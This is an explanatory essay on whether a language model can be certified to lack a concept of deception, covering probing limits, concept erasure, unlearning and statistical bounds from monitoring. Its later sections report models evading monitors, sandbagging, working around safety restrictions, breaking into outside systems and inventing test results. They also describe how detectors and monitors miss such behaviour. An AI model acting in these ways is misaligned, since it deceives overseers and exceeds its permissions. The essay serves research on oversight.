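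Researchers could test the honesty reading with questions whose answers they know. After the same prompt about focusing, they could suppress the features and ask the model whether it has hands or ate breakfast that morning. If it started saying yes, suppression was not making it more honest. They could also measure how active the features are, without suppressing them, when the model denies being conscious and when it denies having a driving licence. If the features were equally active both times, their activity would not be evidence that only the denial of consciousness was a lie.

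## Could anyone certify that a model has no concept of deception?

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to certify that its new model has no concept of deception, and the developer answers that its probes have not found one. This would be weak support for the certificate. To show that a model has the concept, a researcher needs one good case: an internal state that carries information about deception, which the model uses and can combine with other concepts. To show that the model lacks it, she has to rule out every state, and every combination of states, that could play this role. If E is the set of all possible encodings, the two claims are:

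- The model has the concept if at least one encoding in E represents deception.
- The model lacks the concept if no encoding in E represents deception.

E is very large. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every word or fragment of a word. If a concept could depend on any two numbers in the same layer, there would be about 2.7 billion pairs to check. Larger groups of numbers, or combinations of numbers from several words, would add to that total.

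Sometimes we can show that a system has no concept of deception without searching its internals. A thermostat senses only temperature, so its internal state cannot differ between a room where someone is lying and an equally warm room where nobody is. Someone could argue similarly about a network that only predicts how proteins fold. These arguments rely on what a system cannot do, so they don't help with a language model, which can discuss lying at length.

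### A property with no direction

A lie involves a mismatch between what a speaker believes and what they say. Suppose one layer of a model stores two numbers about a claim. A is 1 if the model represents the claim as true and 0 if it represents the claim as false. B is 1 if the model is about to affirm the claim and 0 if it is about to deny it. A and B mismatch when exactly one of them is 1, so the mismatch is the XOR of A and B.

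| Case | A | B | Mismatch | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represented as false, denied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Represented as false, affirmed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Represented as true, denied | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Represented as true, affirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for both the two mismatches and the two matches. A linear predictor multiplies A and B by fixed weights and adds a constant, so its average prediction is the same for both groups.

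Researchers usually train probes with a convex loss, which means that the loss for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Replacing every prediction in a group with the group's average prediction therefore cannot increase the loss. Both groups have the same average prediction, so no linear predictor can do better than one that gives the same answer for every activation. With squared error, always predicting 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25. Predicting A + B is exactly right in three cases but wrong by 2 in the fourth, which gives an average loss of 1.

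A + B is still informative, because a researcher who flags every case where the sum is above 0.5 will be right in three cases out of four. No weighted sum of A and B can classify all four cases correctly. The scores of the two mismatches always have the same total as the scores of the other two cases, so the mismatches cannot both score higher than both of the others.

The next layer of the network can compute the mismatch exactly:

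mismatch = max(0, A + B) − 2 × max(0, A + B − 1)

Networks commonly contain units that replace negative numbers with zero, and this takes only two of them. A linear probe on the first layer would miss a property that the network was one step away from using. A probe on the next layer would find it, so the example mainly shows the risk of searching too few layers. But nobody has shown that every concept a network uses appears at some layer in a form that a linear probe can read.

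The choice of examples matters too. If the researcher studies only claims that the model affirms, B is always 1 and the mismatch is 1 − A, so a linear probe can detect it perfectly. On denials, the same probe would get every case wrong, much as the probe trained on conversations with allies did in Jayabahu's game.

### A search without limits

A more powerful probe could classify all four cases correctly by computing the XOR of A and B itself, whether or not any later layer of the model combined them. If no layer did, the model would represent A and B but not the concept, which only the probe would have computed.

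Activations preserve so much of the text that a probe as capable as a good reader could detect fraud or sarcasm even in a network with random weights. A search limited to linear encodings can miss the concept, but an unlimited search will therefore find almost any concept in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues described the same dilemma for alignment maps.

Researchers can use a control task, a check included in Barez and colleagues' survey, to find out how much a probe itself contributes to its results. Researchers give words arbitrary labels and train the probe on those as well. If it scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the arbitrary ones, its success may come more from its own ability to memorise than from the model. That would justify discounting some positive results, but researchers can't use a control task to determine how complicated an encoding can be and still belong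 to the model.

An intervention would be more informative. A researcher who suspected that A and B worked together could change one of them and check whether the model then behaved as if there were a mismatch. But she can only test encodings she has thought of.

### Removing the concept

A developer who cannot show that a concept is absent might try to remove it. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation, as in the XOR example. Their method for erasing a concept, also called LEACE, makes these averages equal while minimizing the average squared distance the activations move.

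The method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and reverses the rescaling. Suppose there are four equally common activations, two from lies and two from honest statements.

| Statement | Original activation | After LEACE | With the first number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
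| Lie | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Honest | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Honest | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first number is higher for lies on average, while the second has the same average for both groups. Setting the first number to 0 would make the groups identical but would also destroy the relation between the two numbers. LEACE replaces the first number with the best linear estimate of it from the second. This also makes the groups identical, but the average squared change is 1 instead of 2.

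LEACE would leave the activations in the XOR example unchanged. The averages are already equal, so it has nothing to remove, and the next layer can still compute the mismatch.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when lies and honest statements have equal averages. For example, if three lies score 1, 1 and −2 and three honest statements all score 0, both averages are 0. But a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement two-thirds of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.67.

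Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, removing information about gender from the activations of the language model BERT. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE makes the average activations equal for women and men overall, but not necessarily for female and male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall guarantee from a stricter one that holds separately within each category of the task.

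Belrose and colleagues also removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several larger language models, one layer at a time because editing one layer changes the activations in the next. LLaMA 7B's average loss when predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relied on the information. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other useful features. If a developer erased "deception" with a crude method and the model then stopped deceiving, it might have stopped only because the method made it worse at everything.

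Software can label parts of speech automatically, but nobody has reliable labels for deception. If labels meant for deception actually record disobedience, LEACE will equalise the averages for disobedience instead. Belrose and colleagues also doubt that anyone who lacks detailed knowledge of how the data arose can make a concept impossible to recover from activations without destroying other information.

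Later experiments tried to remove knowledge from the model itself. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had apparently unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. For the unlearning methods tested, this restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on the other facts. Nobody could have guessed those from the facts used in retraining, so most of the information had still been in the weights. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Their models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

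Filtering therefore gives better evidence that a model lacks some specialised knowledge. Deception would be much harder to filter out, because a developer would have to remove most novels, a lot of history and law, and many ordinary conversations. Even then, a user could explain the concept in a prompt.

### Misleading without the concept

Even a correct certificate might not give the regulator the reassurance it wanted, because a system could mislead people without having a concept of deception. Suppose a system learns to write progress reports that attract few questions. It gradually stops mentioning missed deadlines, because readers ask about them, and the readers come to believe that the project is on schedule. The system represents deadlines, reports and questions, but it might not represent its readers' beliefs.

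In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a subtler version of this problem. He imagines an AI system that sends experiments to a laboratory and has learned in training to drop any line of thought resembling deception. Some of its instructions lead to long delays because people are checking them. The system treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle and applies general problem-solving methods that have worked on other tasks, which lead it to a plan that reduces both the delays and the checking. Soares concludes that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts", because whether misleading people would help a system achieve its goals is a fact about its situation. A system that is good at exploiting useful facts may exploit this one without any single step looking deceptive.

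Soares calls his story unlikely and overly specific, and he offers no experiment. The system in the story has an internal detector for deceptive thoughts, so it may well have the concept of deception but not apply it. The story therefore shows most directly that a monitor could detect no deceptive thought while a system misled people. The system that writes reports is a clearer example of misleading without the concept, although its behaviour is much less flexible.

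*Thoughts on Solving Deep Deception*, a reply to Soares, describes organisms selected for how well they replicated, and locates the deception more in their environment and overseer than in the organisms. This seems right for simple cases, such as the stick insect. It is less convincing for a system that keeps finding new ways to prevent questions as its readers change. To do that well, the system would probably have to predict what readers would conclude from each report and which conclusions were wrong. Together, its separate concepts would then serve many of the functions of a concept of deception.

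Whether these components amount to a concept of deception depends on whether the system can reuse the combination elsewhere. A researcher could tell the system a story in which a builder hides a crack from a customer, then ask what the customer believes and what she would do if she knew about the crack. If the system could not answer, it would have a skill for preventing questions in its own reports but no general concept of deception. Someone worried about those reports would have much the same problem either way.

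Soares describes two kinds of solution. One is to ensure that a system's thoughts never combine to produce deception, which he thinks would require a deep understanding of how it reasons. The other is to build a system that would not advance its goals by deceiving. Such a system could have the concept of deception and even consider deceiving, but would decide against it.

### Why absence is implausible

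A model trained on human text has to predict what people write about lying. In a crime novel, the detective may know that the butler is lying while the butler thinks he has fooled her, and the next line of dialogue depends on both facts. Someone who only knew which words often appear near "lie" would predict such lines badly. A model that predicts them well across thousands of stories probably has some reusable way of representing that one person is trying to make another believe something false.

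The behaviour of recent models supports this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test that pressures the model to contradict its stated beliefs. The model sometimes agreed to write that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false, and it went along partly because it judged the request to be low-harm. Testers also told the model to complete a side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic rates it among the most capable models it has tested at such tasks. It is hard to see how a model could follow this instruction in varied situations without representing what the monitor would suspect.

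None of this shows that the model's concept is the same as ours. It might have separate concepts for fraud, bluffing, tact and fiction, with no single state that covers exactly the cases we call deception. It might also group some of these cases differently than we do. A heading in an earlier Anthropic system card refers to a model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". A model that treated the two as one category would have a concept that overlaps with ours without matching it. But a certificate that current language models have nothing like a concept of deception would almost certainly be false.

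That need not alarm the regulator. People need a concept of deception to avoid being deceived, to write honest summaries of fraud trials, and to recognise when a true statement would be misleading. A model without the concept might be less honest, because it could not notice when it had given someone a false impression.

### What a certificate could say

A developer could support a more limited statement. Here is an invented example:

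In October, a probe for statements a model knows are false monitored 3,000 randomly chosen coding sessions. Reviewers examined every alarm and did not confirm any falsehoods. In similar sessions where testers had planted lies, the probe caught 80% of them.

This specifies the signal, the method and the kind of situation, and another laboratory could repeat the test. It leaves open whether the model has a concept of deception.

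A common rule in statistics turns such a result into a limit on how often something happens. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 tests produce no events, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the event rate. A higher rate is possible, but the chance of seeing no events would then be less than 5%.

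The rule assumes that the test would catch every event. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*), which is 0.125% for the probe in the example. If nobody knows what fraction the probe catches, there is no bound on the true rate. A probe that raises false alarms on 2% of honest sessions would also produce about 60 alarms in 3,000 such sessions, so a finding of "no events" depends on the judgment of whoever reviews the alarms.

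The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 sessions are ten slight variations on each of 300 tasks, the real bound may be closer to 1%. Even a low bound allows many events when a model is widely used, since 0.1% of a million sessions is 1,000.

Anthropic searched for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, in random samples of 500 transcripts from tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, the rate of transcripts that would get a higher rating is below about 0.6% in the first set and 1% in the second, with 95% confidence in each bound. These bounds apply only to the grader's ratings, and the grader could miss subtle cases. The 500 transcripts also came from a version of the model without safeguards, so they are only indirect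 evidence about the released version.

Detecting rarer behaviour requires a much larger sample. Anthropic also found cases where the model worked around safety restrictions during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at a rate of 0.01%, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 independent tests would find no cases.

Calculations of this kind don't cover situations missing from the sample. In another 2026 assessment, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three break-ins at outside systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish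 evaluations from real use, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Finding nothing can still be evidence of absence, if the detector would probably have found something that was there. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model regularly lies about its work, and we run a detector that never raises false alarms. If the detector would catch such a model 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would catch one only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. Planting known lies to measure how often the detector catches them is therefore as important as running it on ordinary conversations, although planted lies may be easier to catch than real ones.

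### Evidence from inside models in 2026

In their 2026 reports, developers used evidence from inside models mostly to find and explain problems. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described experimenting with activation oracles, SAE features and other methods as practical tools for investigation. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability as one of several reasons to think a model could not undermine the company's assessment of it.

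By September, internal evidence had a larger role. For the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator the English descriptions produced by a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looked for places where these descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model wrote. In one case, the model could not run code but wrote that its new strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its test runs. According to the descriptions, it had never run the test and was inventing the results.

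This is suggestive, but an attentive reader of the conversation could have worked out that no test had taken place, and the autoencoder may have reconstructed the text and made the same inference. A somewhat stronger case comes from a long simulated conversation with a distressed user, where the descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. In the original work on these autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked similar findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

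Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant misalignment concern. It analyzed transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, using activations from an early snapshot of the model. The analysis therefore shows what can happen inside such a model, but not how often this happens in the released version. On strategic deception, the system card says only that monitoring "did not find any instances" of the long-horizon kind.

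Anthropic's broader claims rest on more than internal evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way the company trained its current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument supports a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if the same error would not undermine them all, and the report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

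OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses deception mainly through behaviour. It reports, for example, how the model acts when its search tool is broken and how well a monitor can follow its written reasoning. It also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and much non-public information. Unedited reasoning can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out, but reading it cannot replace measuring what a model represents but does not write down.

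In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company still judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by relying on impressions formed from a large amount of data. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI systems reliably safe, because a deceptive system could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts that tests of behaviour have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has comparable ones, including errors in its best tools. He adds that researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and that nobody knows whether they would need to understand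 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. In a later interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that he did not think anything else could guarantee honesty either.

Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods whose mistakes are not closely correlated. Suppose a probe misses 20% of lies and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of lies will get past both. If the monitor also misses every lie that the probe misses, 20% will get past both, and adding the monitor gains nothing. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable when it can reveal something that the text does not, but it is also hardest to check in those cases.

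A reader of Nanda's essay proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a concept is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. One objection in the replies was that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Another was that a reconstruction built from labelled features can contain information that the labels leave out, so a model rebuilt entirely from familiar concepts might still do something nobody had understood.
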